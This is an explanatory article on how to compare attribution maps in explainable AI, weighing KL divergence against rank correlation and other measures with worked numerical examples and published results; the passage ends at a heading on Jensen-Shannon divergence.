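# Comparing attribution maps: rank correlation, KL divergence and other similarity measures

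## Attribution maps and the reasons for comparing two of them

An attribution map is a set of scores for how much each input feature of a machine-learning model mattered to one output for one input. A feature may be a pixel of an image, a token (a word or piece of a word) of a text, or a column of a table. Attribution maps are also called saliency maps, heatmaps or feature attributions. Researchers compute them because a neural network with millions of learned weights is too large for anyone to read, and a map at least shows which features a single prediction depended on. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations of AI models, defines a feature attribution as a vector of numbers, usually as long as the input, whose entries may be positive or negative.

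An invented example shows what such a vector looks like. An image of three by three pixels has ink in the middle column, with 1 for ink and 0 for blank paper. A simple model scores the image for "vertical bar" by giving weight 2 to the top and bottom pixels of the middle column and weight −2 to the left and right pixels of the middle row. The centre has weight 0 because a horizontal bar would cover it too. The image scores 4.

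```
image        share of the score      weight in the model
0 1 0              0 2 0                   0  2  0
0 1 0              0 0 0                  -2  0 -2
0 1 0              0 2 0                   0  2  0
```

The second grid divides the score of 4 among the pixels that produced it. The third also gives −2 to two blank pixels, because ink there would have counted against "vertical bar". Both are reasonable attribution maps for the same model, image and output, but they differ in two of nine entries.

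Words in a text can be scored the same way. Suppose a model judges "The plot was thin but funny" to be a favourable review, and the scores for that verdict are 0.0 for "The", 0.1 for "plot", 0.0 for "was", −0.5 for "thin", 0.2 for "but" and 0.9 for "funny". These are signed attributions, and the negative score for "thin" marks evidence against the output. Absolute attributions drop the sign, which moves "thin" from last place among the six words to second.

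### Four ways of producing the scores

Gradient saliency measures how fast the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. A pixel's score is the partial derivative of the class score (the number the network gives to, say, "panda") with respect to that pixel, and one backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all pixels. In the bar example, gradient saliency gives the third grid. The derivative has a sign, but many authors discard it; *How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) includes the absolute value in its definition. Raw gradient maps are noisy, with very different scores on neighbouring pixels. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the maps of many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added (60 copies in the experiments of Fel and colleagues).

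Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, often an all-black image. It moves from the baseline b to the real input x in small steps, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the straight line from b to x

S is the class score. The attribution scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, so in the example the method gives the second grid, which sums to 4. Its maps are signed. A pixel that equals the baseline gets exactly zero, so the map of a handwritten digit on a black background is sparse, with most entries 0 and the rest tracing the digit.

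Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, each marking where some learned pattern occurs in the image. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. The resulting map is non-negative and smooth. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* that the method discards evidence against the class and that the size of the grids limits how fine the map can be.

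LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It divides an image into patches of adjoining pixels (or a text into words), blanks out random selections of them, records the output each time, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients are the scores, signed and constant within each patch. With few trials, they are mostly noise. Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, cut images of handwritten digits into 50 patches and trained a second network to predict LIME's maps from the images. When LIME ran 10 trials per image, too few to determine 50 coefficients, the predicted maps had a rank correlation of about 0.02 with LIME's maps. With 100 trials, the correlation rose to about 0.45.

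Words like "sparse" and "noisy" are less precise than they sound. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) applied five measures of how strongly a map concentrates its scores to six attribution methods, and the measures gave conflicting results. IDGI, a variant of Integrated Gradients, puts most of its total score on a few isolated pixels, so its maps look concentrated by the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. But the scores around those pixels still fluctuate, so the same maps look busy by measures based on entropy or on how well the image compresses.

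### How many scores a map has

The dimension of a map, d, is the number of features in it. Dimension matters when choosing a similarity measure. Some researchers prefer Spearman rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, because they think Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the main alternative from information theory, provides little information when a map has thousands of entries. Typical dimensions span several orders of magnitude.

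| Map | Dimension |
|---|---|
| Text prompt, one score per token | tens to hundreds |
| Grad-CAM for a 224 by 224 image, before enlargement | 7 × 7 = 49 |
| LIME on a handwritten digit, with Tan's patches | 50 |
| Handwritten digit (MNIST) | 28 × 28 = 784 |
| Small photograph (CIFAR-10) | 32 × 32 = 1,024 |
| Satellite image (EuroSAT) | 64 × 64 = 4,096 |
| Photograph at a common input size (ImageNet) | 224 × 224 = 50,176 |

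These figures assume one score per pixel. A colour image has three values per pixel, and authors usually merge the three scores, for instance by adding them. With text, authors may leave out some tokens. For example, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) drops punctuation and formatting marks before comparing attributions.

The nominal dimension can greatly overstate how much information a map contains. The network that Stefani and colleagues used has a last grid of 14 by 14 for images of 448 by 448 pixels, or one cell for every 32 pixels in each direction. At the same ratio, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives the 7 by 7 grid in the table. Stretching those 49 numbers over 50,176 pixels adds no information, and neither does spreading LIME's 50 coefficients over 784 pixels. Anyone making an argument about what happens "in 50,000 dimensions" therefore has to specify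 which kind of map it concerns.

### What people compare maps for

A high similarity score is a good result in some tasks and a bad one in others, such as randomisation checks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared each new map with the original. A high score here means that the map does not depend on what the network learned, so it cannot help anyone debug that network. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency, failed this check, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison kept the signs. A companion test compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, and a high score is equally bad there.

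In tests of stability under retraining, a high similarity score is usually better. Fel and colleagues trained five networks, each on a different 80% of the same data, and compared their maps for the same image. If the maps are similar, the explanation does not depend on a handful of training examples. But they want similar maps only when both networks classify the image correctly. When one is right and the other is wrong, a high score counts against the explanation, because the same evidence should not account for two contradictory answers.

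A related family of tests keeps the network fixed and changes the input slightly, for example by adding faint noise. A high score means that the explanation stays nearly the same when the change to the input is too small to matter. Dembinsky and colleagues list 19 works that propose such tests. Tan objects that the altered images may be unlike anything the network saw in training, so a low score could reflect the unusual input more than a fault in the attribution method.

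When researchers compare two methods on the same prediction, such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, they take a high score as a sign that both methods have identified the same features. The review lists 19 works of this kind as well, many of which use one trusted method as the reference. It also reports the serious objection that two methods may agree because they share an assumption, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

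Measuring agreement with human attention requires a second map that shows where people looked. Stefani and colleagues made theirs from eye-tracking recordings of people viewing birds, faces and chest X-rays. A high score means that the model relied on the regions where people looked, but it does not make the map correct. If a network recognises birds by the branches behind them, a perfectly accurate map would get a low score.

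The most recent use is to compare a language model's answer with its explanation of that answer. Admoni and colleagues compute one map for the answer and another for the explanation, both over the words of the prompt. A high similarity score means that the explanation draws on the same words as the answer (in one of their examples, "sails" and "windy").

### Why no measure is the obvious one

The scores have no common unit. A gradient is the change in the class score per unit of brightness, while Integrated Gradients divides up the class score itself. Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by the activations of an inner layer, and a LIME coefficient estimates the effect of keeping a patch of the image. Maps from different methods therefore cannot be subtracted directly, so researchers rescale them first. Rescaling loses some of the scores' original meaning. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, map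 all scores to the range from −1 to 1 and acknowledge that Integrated Gradients scores then no longer add up to the model's output.

Researchers usually have no true attribution map to compare against, because producing one would require knowing how the model reasons, which is what the map was meant to reveal. Some benchmarks get around this with synthetic data in which only certain features determine the label, but even then a network may reach the answer in a way the designers did not intend. In ordinary use, a similarity score can show that two maps agree but not that either is right, and the similarity measures themselves cannot be tested against known correct answers.

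The researcher therefore has to decide what should count as a difference. The earlier map of the vertical bar, with a 2 at the top, a 2 at the bottom and zeros elsewhere, can change in several ways. Multiplying it by ten changes only the size of the scores. Replacing the two 2s with a 3 and a 1 keeps the total and the pixels the same, but it changes each pixel's share and ranks one above the other, where before they were tied. Flipping the signs turns evidence for the bar into evidence against it. Moving the map one column to the left puts both scores on the blank background beside the bar. A pixel-by-pixel measure then gives no overlap with the original, just as it would if the scores had moved to the far edge of a much larger image.

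Which of these changes should lower the similarity depends on the purpose of the comparison. Human gaze has no negative values, so Stefani and colleagues set all negative attributions to zero before comparing. *Attention IoU* (2025), a study of bias in a face-recognition dataset, introduces a measure that ignores both the area of a region and the overall scale of the scores, so that large regions such as hair and small ones such as the eyes are treated alike. Neither choice would suit a randomisation check whose result depends on the signs of the attributions.

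Measures based on different choices can give very different scores for the same maps. On chest X-rays, Stefani and colleagues compared one model's maps with a radiologist's gaze. A similarity score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL divergence, was 0.82, where 1 means identical. The Pearson correlation was −0.01, which means almost no linear relation. They conclude that the model found the right region but weighted it wrongly. That may be so, but two nearly uniform maps with unrelated variations would also score high on the first measure and near zero on the second.

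Fel and colleagues considered six candidates before settling on rank correlation, and called the measurement of similarity between explanations "still an open problem". Five years later, researchers had still not converged on a measure. Dembinsky and colleagues name 17 for attribution maps alone, counting all Lₚ distances (which include ordinary straight-line distance) as one. They cite 19 works that use distances or related losses, 12 that use Spearman or Kendall rank correlation, and another 14 that turn each map into a yes-or-no mask and then score it like a classifier. These counts understate everyday use, since the review included only works that introduced their own evaluation method. The list also includes overlap of the top-ranked features, structural similarity, the earth mover's distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence, but not KL divergence.

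## How KL divergence is computed on attribution maps

KL divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another. If P and Q are two maps of non-negative scores that each add up to 1, then

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all features i of Pᵢ × log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The formula comes from coding theory. Suppose we draw features at random, feature i with probability Pᵢ, and encode each draw using shorter codewords for likelier features. The best code for P gives feature i a codeword of length log(1/Pᵢ), and the best code for Q gives it one of length log(1/Qᵢ). KL divergence is the average extra length per draw from using Q's code instead of P's, so it is the information lost when Q is used in place of P. It is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) with natural logarithms, which all the worked examples below use. It is zero for identical maps, positive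 for all others, and has no upper limit.

The earlier map of the vertical bar has a 2 at the top, a 2 at the bottom and zeros elsewhere, so each 2 is a 0.5 share of the total. Changing the 2s to a 3 and a 1 makes the shares 0.75 and 0.25, and the KL divergence between the original and changed maps is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25), or about 0.14. Swapping the two maps gives about 0.13, because KL divergence is asymmetric. The difference is small here but can be much larger when one map has zeros where the other doesn't.

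Attribution scores are not probabilities, so computing KL divergence requires converting them into a probability distribution first. Stefani and colleagues convert both attribution maps and gaze recordings before comparing them, and write that the conversion determines which properties of the explanation survive.

### From scores to shares

Negative scores have to be removed before the analyst can normalize a map by dividing by its total. The second map of the vertical bar, the one with the model's weights, has two scores of 2 and two of −2, which add up to zero, so it can't be divided by its total. Setting the negative scores to zero and then normalizing gives 0.5 at the top and 0.5 at the bottom. This map is identical to the first one, so the divergence between them is 0. Taking absolute values instead gives four pixels 0.25 each. The divergence is then 0.69 with the first map as P, and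 infinite with the first map as Q. Taking absolute values also makes a map indistinguishable from its own negative, so two explanations that contradict each other at every pixel have a divergence of 0.

Stefani and colleagues set negative scores to zero to match human gaze, and describe this as a deliberate restriction of the hypothesis they test. Zeroing affects only one of the three model families in their study, since the attribution methods they use for the other two never produce negative scores.

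Stefani and colleagues' full procedure has four steps: stretch the map to the size of the image, set negative scores to zero, rescale so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest 1, and divide by the total. The third step puts at least one zero into every map because it subtracts the minimum. Without this step, scores of 5, 6 and 7 would become shares of 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39; with it, they become 0, 0.33 and 0.67. Zeros can make plain KL divergence infinite, but Stefani and colleagues avoid this problem by using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite.

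Softmax normalisation avoids both problems because it exponentiates every score before dividing by the total, so it accepts negative scores and never yields an exact zero. In the map of the model's weights, a pixel at 2 gets 37% of the total, a pixel at 0 gets 5%, and a pixel at −2 gets 0.7%. Softmax therefore treats strong evidence against the output as the least important part of the image, below blank pixels that had no effect.

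A worse defect is that softmax depends on the units of the scores. The vertical bar's map has no important pixel in common with the map for a horizontal bar, whose two non-zero scores lie on the left and right pixels. If the non-zero scores in both maps are 0.02, the divergence after softmax is 0.00009, which looks like near-perfect agreement. It rises to 1.2 if the scores are 2, and to 20 if they are 20. Scores from different attribution methods have no common unit, so comparing the methods after softmax partly measures the difference in scale. Sum normalisation removes scale, but it makes the divergence between the two bars infinite in every case, and the analyst then has to deal with that.

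### Zeros and the smoothing constant

The formula divides by zero whenever Q is zero at a feature where P is not. Analysts prevent this by adding a smoothing constant to Q. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) uses 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, MATLAB's built-in precision constant. *Learning Human Visual Attention on 3D Surfaces through Geometry-Queried Semantic Priors* (2026) uses 10⁻⁸.

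The constant can account for most of the score. Suppose one pixel holds 0.1 of P's total and none of Q's. Its term in the sum is 0.1 × ln(0.1/c), where c is Q's value at that pixel once the constant is applied.

| Value left in Q at the empty pixel | Contribution of the pixel to KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.4 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.1 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 |
| 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 |

Each tenfold cut in the constant adds 2.3 nats times the share of P that Q missed to the divergence, and no value of the constant is a natural choice. The choice can also change which of two maps ranks closer to P. If Q matches P perfectly apart from that one pixel, its total divergence is about 2.0 with a constant of 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.3 with 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A second map that misses nothing but is inaccurate everywhere, with a divergence of 2.5, would rank below Q with the first constant and above it with the second.

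A published constant may not be the one that takes effect, because normalising a map after adding the constant rescales it. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (Wang and Vallejo, 2026) adds 10⁻¹⁰ to every pixel before normalising. Its images have 1,536 by 1,024 pixels. If a map of that size has values between 0 and 1 that average 0.1, its total is about 157,000, and dividing by it shrinks the constant to 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The pixel in the example would then add 3.3 nats instead of 2.1. Saving a map as a compressed image can also undo the smoothing, since Bylinskii and colleagues warn that the file may not preserve such small values.

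A more principled remedy is to blend Q with a uniform map. The result is still a distribution, and the constant can be interpreted as the share of the total spread evenly over all features. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) does this for distributions over data points rather than pixels, and suggests a share of 1/N for N points. According to the paper, the constant serves only to keep the divergence finite. On a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, the same rule would leave 1/784² in an empty pixel, which is the last row of the table.

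### Choosing a direction

KL divergence depends on which map is the reference. If P is the reference, Q is penalized heavily for leaving out pixels that P highlights, but only mildly for highlighting pixels that P does not. For example, let P be the vertical bar's map and Q a blank map that gives each of the nine pixels one ninth of the total. The divergence is ln(4.5), or about 1.5, because Q is nonzero wherever P is. With the two swapped, seven ninths of the reference map's total falls on pixels where the bar's map is zero, and the divergence is 26 with the MATLAB constant.

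When one map is a reference, such as a gaze recording, it is natural to put it first. Bylinskii and colleagues do this, as do Wang and Vallejo. When the maps come from two attribution methods applied to the same prediction, neither is a reference. For pairs without a reference, Bylinskii and colleagues consider the sum of both directions more appropriate. The sum treats the maps alike, but it is still sensitive to zeros. For the bar and the blank map it is 27.5, nearly all of it from the direction affected by the empty pixels.

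### A blank map that beats a person

The best-known demonstration of how zeros affect KL divergence comes from eye tracking. Bylinskii and colleagues analysed eight measures for scoring saliency models (here, models that predict where people will look in an image). They used the MIT300 benchmark, in which 39 people viewed each of 300 natural images for two seconds. For each image, they blurred the recorded fixations into a smooth map and tested how well several simple baselines predicted it.

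One stand-in was the map of a single observer, scored against the fixations of all the others and averaged over observers. Another was the fixation map of a different, randomly chosen image. The remaining two used no data from the viewers. One was a uniform map, and the other was a blob in the centre, where people tend to look in any photograph. The table gives four of the eight measures. Histogram intersection adds up the smaller of the two maps' shares at each pixel, and earth mover's distance measures how much of one map's total must be moved, and how far, to match the other.

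| Stand-in | KL (lower is better) | Pearson correlation (higher is better) | Histogram intersection (higher is better) | Earth mover's distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central blob | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 3.72 |
| Uniform map | 2.09 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 6.35 |
| Fixations from another image | 6.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 4.59 |
| One human observer | 6.19 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 3.48 |

KL divergence scores one viewer's fixations on an image as a worse predictor of other viewers' fixations than a blank map, and no better than fixations from an unrelated photograph. Pearson correlation and earth mover's distance both rank that viewer's fixations as the best predictor of the three.

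This happens because an observer typically makes only four to six fixations in two seconds, so that person's map is close to zero over most of the image. Other people look at some of those places, and each one incurs the penalty from the constant. The uniform map avoids this penalty because it has no zeros, even though it contains no information. In a second experiment that isolated the effect, Bylinskii and colleagues set a random quarter of the above-average pixels in the crowd's own map to zero. The Pearson correlation with the original was still 0.85, but KL divergence rose from 0 to 2.55, which is worse than the uniform map's score.

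Bylinskii and colleagues still recommend KL divergence for models built to output probabilities, with some probability reserved for every location, and for tasks such as target detection where a miss has serious consequences. A zero in a probability map means that a fixation there is impossible, so a severe penalty is appropriate if one occurs. Spreading probability evenly is therefore a better prediction of where the next viewer will look than placing all of it on one person's five fixations. The paper adds that a different blur or more smoothing might improve the single observer's score. For a benchmark that accepts maps of any kind, it recommends Pearson correlation or a closely related measure.

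This defence is sound for gaze prediction but hard to extend to attribution maps. Integrated Gradients assigns zero to a pixel that equals the baseline, and Grad-CAM assigns zero where the weighted sum is negative, so neither zero means "impossible". Bylinskii and colleagues themselves note that dividing a map by its total does not make it probabilistic if its designers did not intend it to be.

### KL divergence in current work

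KL divergence is still a standard measure for gaze. *From Scene to Object* (2026) uses it as one of five measures to evaluate predictions of where drivers look, and *ARGaze* (2026) trains a model to minimise it when predicting gaze in first-person video. *GROW²* (2026) applies it to maps of the usable parts of a robot's tools. *ARGaze* and *GROW²* describe their smoothing constant only as a small number added for numerical stability. Judging by the figures above, that description is too vague to determine the score.

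Wang and Vallejo's results show that the choice of measure can change which model ranks best. They asked four vision-language models to predict where people would look in 33 scenes and compared the predictions with the gaze of ten participants. Gemini Pro ranked first by Pearson correlation (0.57) but last by KL divergence (2.75), while GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.52 and the best KL divergence (1.77). They infer that Gemini Pro finds the right places but distributes intensity less like people do. The same pattern would also appear if Gemini Pro's maps were emptier, and the averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

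Researchers who evaluate explanations have borrowed these measures from the gaze literature. Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, used KL divergence and nine other measures to compare attribution maps for images of lymph node tissue with the maps of a network designed to be interpretable. They remarked that KL divergence penalises very sparse maps. Others now prefer Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that is bounded. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) uses it to find images on which two models' attribution maps differ most. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, screened 11 similarity functions for a training penalty on overlapping Grad-CAM maps. They kept five, including Jensen-Shannon distance but not KL divergence.

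Plain KL divergence is still used for attribution maps. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds datasets in which one component of the input, such as a bird's wing, can be removed, and uses the resulting drops in the model's output as the reference map. On silhouettes of birds, LIME had the best KL divergence of six methods (1.22) but the worst histogram intersection (0.29). LIME scores whole patches at a time, so it probably leaves fewer empty pixels where the reference has weight.

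Their tabular data had only three features, so a blank map that gives each feature one third can never have a KL divergence above ln 3, or 1.10, whatever the reference is. Yet the average was 3.81 for LIME, 2.32 for KernelSHAP (another method that works by removing features) and 1.98 for Integrated Gradients. If the maps were normalised to sum to 1, as the measure requires, averages that high require scores near zero on features that mattered. The average for Integrated Gradients was above the blank map's maximum even though its average histogram intersection with the reference was 0.64.

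## Whether high dimension makes KL divergence uninformative

Published values do not fit well with some researchers' expectation that KL divergence provides little information about maps with thousands of entries. Wang and Vallejo's gaze maps have 1.6 million pixels, and their four models' scores ranged from 1.77 to 2.75. These scores are moderate and separate the models. LIME's average KL divergence was higher, at 3.81, on Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' tables of just three features.

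In practice, KL divergence can still easily give useless values, such as 0.0001 for every pair of maps or 27 for every unrelated pair. These values have identifiable causes, most of which would create the same problem in a small map.

### Two meanings of "high-dimensional"

KL divergence is hard to estimate between distributions over a high-dimensional space. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and wants to know how far the distribution that produced them is from another one. Each image is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Cutting every axis in half divides the space into 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) cells, and 10,000 images leave almost all of them empty. The analyst has to guess the probabilities of the empty cells, and the KL divergence depends heavily on the guess.

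An attribution map for one digit is a single distribution over 784 pixels. The attribution method gives every pixel a score, so the KL divergence between two maps is a sum of 784 known terms and does not have to be estimated from samples.

Gaze maps are an intermediate case. Bylinskii and colleagues treat recorded fixations as a sample from an underlying distribution, which they approximate by blurring the fixations. Sampling error matters because a viewer makes only a few fixations. But the fixations lie in two dimensions, and a finer pixel grid adds no uncertainty if the blur covers the same part of the image.

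### Reasons researchers give for rank correlation

A non-exhaustive search found no papers that choose Spearman because maps have many entries. The papers it found give other reasons. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which tests whether explanations of tabular data survive small changes to the input, uses rank measures because they ignore scale and emphasise relative importance. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023), which compares attribution maps with maps made by people, chooses Spearman because the maps are sparse and their scores are not normally distributed. Adebayo and colleagues use Spearman with and without signs alongside two image-based measures, and describe the set as covering a broad notion of similarity.

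Ignoring scale is an advantage over KL divergence after softmax, but KL divergence after sum normalisation ignores scale too. The point about normality is weaker, because computing a Pearson correlation or a KL divergence doesn't require normally distributed scores. Normality matters mainly for the standard significance test of a Pearson correlation.

### Softmax on small scores

Softmax turns small scores into a nearly uniform distribution, and any two nearly uniform distributions have a KL divergence close to zero. A short derivation shows how close. Let a and b be the scores in the two maps, D the difference a − b at each feature, and m the average of D weighted by P. Putting the softmax formula into the definition of KL divergence gives

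KL(P‖Q) = log of the P-weighted average of exp(m − D)

For small differences, exp(m − D) is about 1 + (m − D) + (m − D)²/2. The middle term averages to zero, and log(1 + x) is about x when x is small. P is nearly uniform, so the weighted average is nearly an ordinary one, and

KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ × variance of (a − b)

The next table applies this to two maps whose scores each have a standard deviation of 0.01.

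| Relation between the maps | Variance of a − b | KL (nats) | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unrelated | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | −1 |

All three KL values round to zero at three decimals, but the unrounded values are in the right order and evenly spaced. If both maps have standard deviation s and their Pearson correlation is r, the formula becomes s² × (1 − r), so dividing the KL divergence by s² gives 1 − r. Information is lost only when the scores are so small that rounding errors dominate the result. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, the KL divergence between unrelated maps is about 0.00000001, which is too small to compute reliably in the single-precision numbers common in neural-network code.

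The number of features does not appear in the formula, but it can affect the KL divergence indirectly by changing the size of the scores. Integrated Gradients divides a fixed amount, the change in the model's output, among all the pixels. An image with 50,176 pixels has 64 times as many as one with 784, so if every score shrinks in proportion, the KL divergence shrinks by a factor of 64², or about 4,000. This is probably the strongest version of the argument that high dimension makes KL divergence uninformative, but multiplying the scores by 64 would restore the original value.

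### Software that averages over pixels

KL divergence is a sum, but some software reports an average. PyTorch's KLDivLoss function, for example, has a default setting, "mean", that divides the sum by the number of elements. A divergence of 1 nat then appears as 0.0013 for a handwritten digit and as 0.00002 for a photograph of 50,176 pixels.

PyTorch's documentation warns about this and recommends "batchmean", which divides by the length of the first axis. That is correct for a batch of maps, where the first axis has one entry per map. For a single map stored as a list of 50,176 numbers, the first axis is the whole list, so the result is again 50,176 times too small. For a map stored as a 224 by 224 grid, it is 224 times too small. The "sum" setting gives the right value for a single pair.

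The error does not change the ranking of maps of the same size, because it divides every value by the same number. It misleads anyone who interprets the value itself or compares results across image sizes.

### No fixed value for unrelated maps

Two unrelated maps have a Spearman correlation of about 0, whatever they look like. The KL divergence between unrelated maps has no fixed value, and the following model shows how much it can vary under sum normalisation.

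Draw every score in both maps independently from the same Gamma distribution. This is a family of distributions over positive numbers in which a shape parameter, k, controls how uneven the draws are. Call the raw scores X in the first map and Y in the second. With many pixels the two totals are almost equal, so they cancel in the ratio P/Q, and

KL(P‖Q) ≈ (average of X log X) / (average of X) − (average of log Y)

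For a Gamma distribution with scale 1, the first term is ψ(k + 1) and the second is ψ(k), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Any other scale adds the same amount to both terms. Since ψ(k + 1) = ψ(k) + 1/k, the KL divergence between unrelated maps tends to 1/k.

| Shape k | Share of the total on the top tenth of pixels | KL between unrelated maps (nats) |
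|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (sparse) | 81% | 10 |
| 1 | 33% | 1 |
| 10 (flat) | 16% | 0.1 |

A KL divergence of 2 indicates strong agreement between two sparse maps, while 0.2 between two flat maps is worse than chance. A reader cannot tell which case applies without knowing the divergence expected by chance.

The number of pixels has almost no effect on these figures. For d pixels the exact average is (1 − 1/d)/k, so with k = 1 it is 0.89 for nine pixels and 0.999 for 784. But the result varies less from pair to pair as the number of pixels grows, which makes it easier to distinguish related maps from unrelated ones. With k = 1, the standard deviation falls from about 0.06 for 784 pixels to 0.007 for 50,176. A KL divergence of 0.9 is therefore unremarkable for two unrelated maps of the smaller size, but at the larger size it is 14 standard deviations below the average for unrelated maps. The benefit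 is smaller for real maps, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar scores and so provide less independent evidence.

### Sparse maps that barely overlap

The Gamma model produces tiny scores but no exact zeros. When maps do contain exact zeros, the KL divergence depends heavily on the smoothing constant. Suppose that two maps of 50,176 pixels each spread their total evenly over a random 5% of the pixels. On average, 95% of the first map's total falls on pixels where the second map is zero. The KL divergence is then about 27 with a smoothing constant of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and about 14 with 10⁻¹⁰.

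In this situation KL divergence is roughly the share of P that Q misses, multiplied by a large number that depends on the constant. Bylinskii and colleagues' deletion experiment fits this description. Deleting a quarter, half and three quarters of the above-average pixels raised the KL divergence to 2.55, 5.64 and 8.18, nearly in proportion to the share deleted, while the Pearson correlation fell to 0.70 at half and 0.50 at three quarters. KL divergence ranked the damaged maps in the right order, so it was informative, but mostly about how much of P was missing from Q.

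*A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside the study of attribution. Across 15 pairs of distributions, differences in KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.81 with a measure of low-probability mass, but only 0.20 to 0.35 with three measures of how broad the distributions were. The paper cautions that the 0.81 correlation is not independent validation, because both quantities come from the same distributions and the analyst chose the threshold for "low".

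### What changes when the image gets larger

The table below gives the value an analyst would see for unrelated maps at two common image sizes under each mechanism above. The third row assumes a true divergence of 1 nat.

| Setting | 784 pixels | 50,176 pixels | Cause of the odd value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, standard deviation of scores 0.01 at both sizes | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Scale of the scores |
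| Softmax, scores shrink as pixels are added | 0.0001 | 0.00000002 | Scale, driven by dimension |
| Software averages over pixels | 0.0013 | 0.00002 | Code |
| Sum normalisation, Gamma scores with k = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Unevenness of the scores |
| Sum normalisation, 5% of pixels non-zero | 31 | 27 | Sparsity and the constant |

Increasing the dimension changes the KL divergence by orders of magnitude in two rows, and in both a single multiplication reverses the change. Under sum normalisation, with the terms added up correctly, a 64-fold increase in dimension barely changes the value. High dimension therefore does not make KL divergence uninformative in general, although someone who used softmax on raw scores, or PyTorch's default setting, would have good reason to think it does.

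### Temperature, pooling and a chance value

Dividing the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before softmax counteracts their small scale. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.01 changes the KL values for identical, unrelated and reversed maps from 0, 0.0001 and 0.0002 to about 0, 1 and 2. For scores that follow a bell curve, the result is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation, so the analyst could have computed r directly. Temperature works less well for sparse maps. If 5 of 50,176 pixels share the whole score equally, their scores are about 100 standard deviations above the rest. If the temperature equals the standard deviation, softmax gives the other pixels almost no probability, and the problem of zeros returns.

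Temperature makes more sense in training, where someone can tune it. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small model to predict how strongly each training example influenced a language model. The aim is a high Spearman correlation with the true influence scores, but ranks change in jumps and so provide no gradient. The paper instead minimises a weighted sum of a Pearson loss and a KL divergence computed after a softmax with a temperature. If the KL term is small, a larger weight can compensate.

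Pooling means dividing the image into blocks and adding up the shares in each. It removes fine-grained noise, which contributes much of the divergence between sparse maps. Under the Gamma model with k = 0.1, pooling 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid lowers the chance value from 10 to 0.04, because each block total is the sum of 256 independent scores and the totals are nearly equal. Pooling can never increase KL divergence, so a lower value after pooling is not in itself evidence of agreement. Pooling also hides differences within a block. A Grad-CAM map has only 49 values before it is enlarged, so comparing the original 7 by 7 grids makes pooling unnecessary and loses no information.

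Blurring is a milder form of the same fix. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) derives a separate map for each similarity measure from one predicted distribution of gaze. For KL divergence and Pearson correlation, it blurs the distribution using a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 35 pixels. Bylinskii and colleagues found that different measures ranked gaze models much more consistently once researchers had tuned the models' blur, scale and preference for the image centre. Much of the disagreement between KL divergence and the other measures therefore came from how the maps were prepared.

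The most useful repair is to report a chance value. An analyst can shuffle the pixels of Q many times, average the resulting KL divergences, and report

1 − KL / (average KL after shuffling)

This score is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones. When the maps are made by applying softmax to small scores of equal spread, it equals the Pearson correlation. A shuffled map is as sparse as the original, unlike a blank map. Bylinskii and colleagues used a blank map as the chance level when they normalised their scores, which is why the gaze map with a quarter of its salient pixels deleted scored worse than chance. Shuffling also destroys any pattern that all maps share, such as higher values near the centre, so a map of the same kind for a different image is a stricter baseline.

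### Jensen-Shannon divergence

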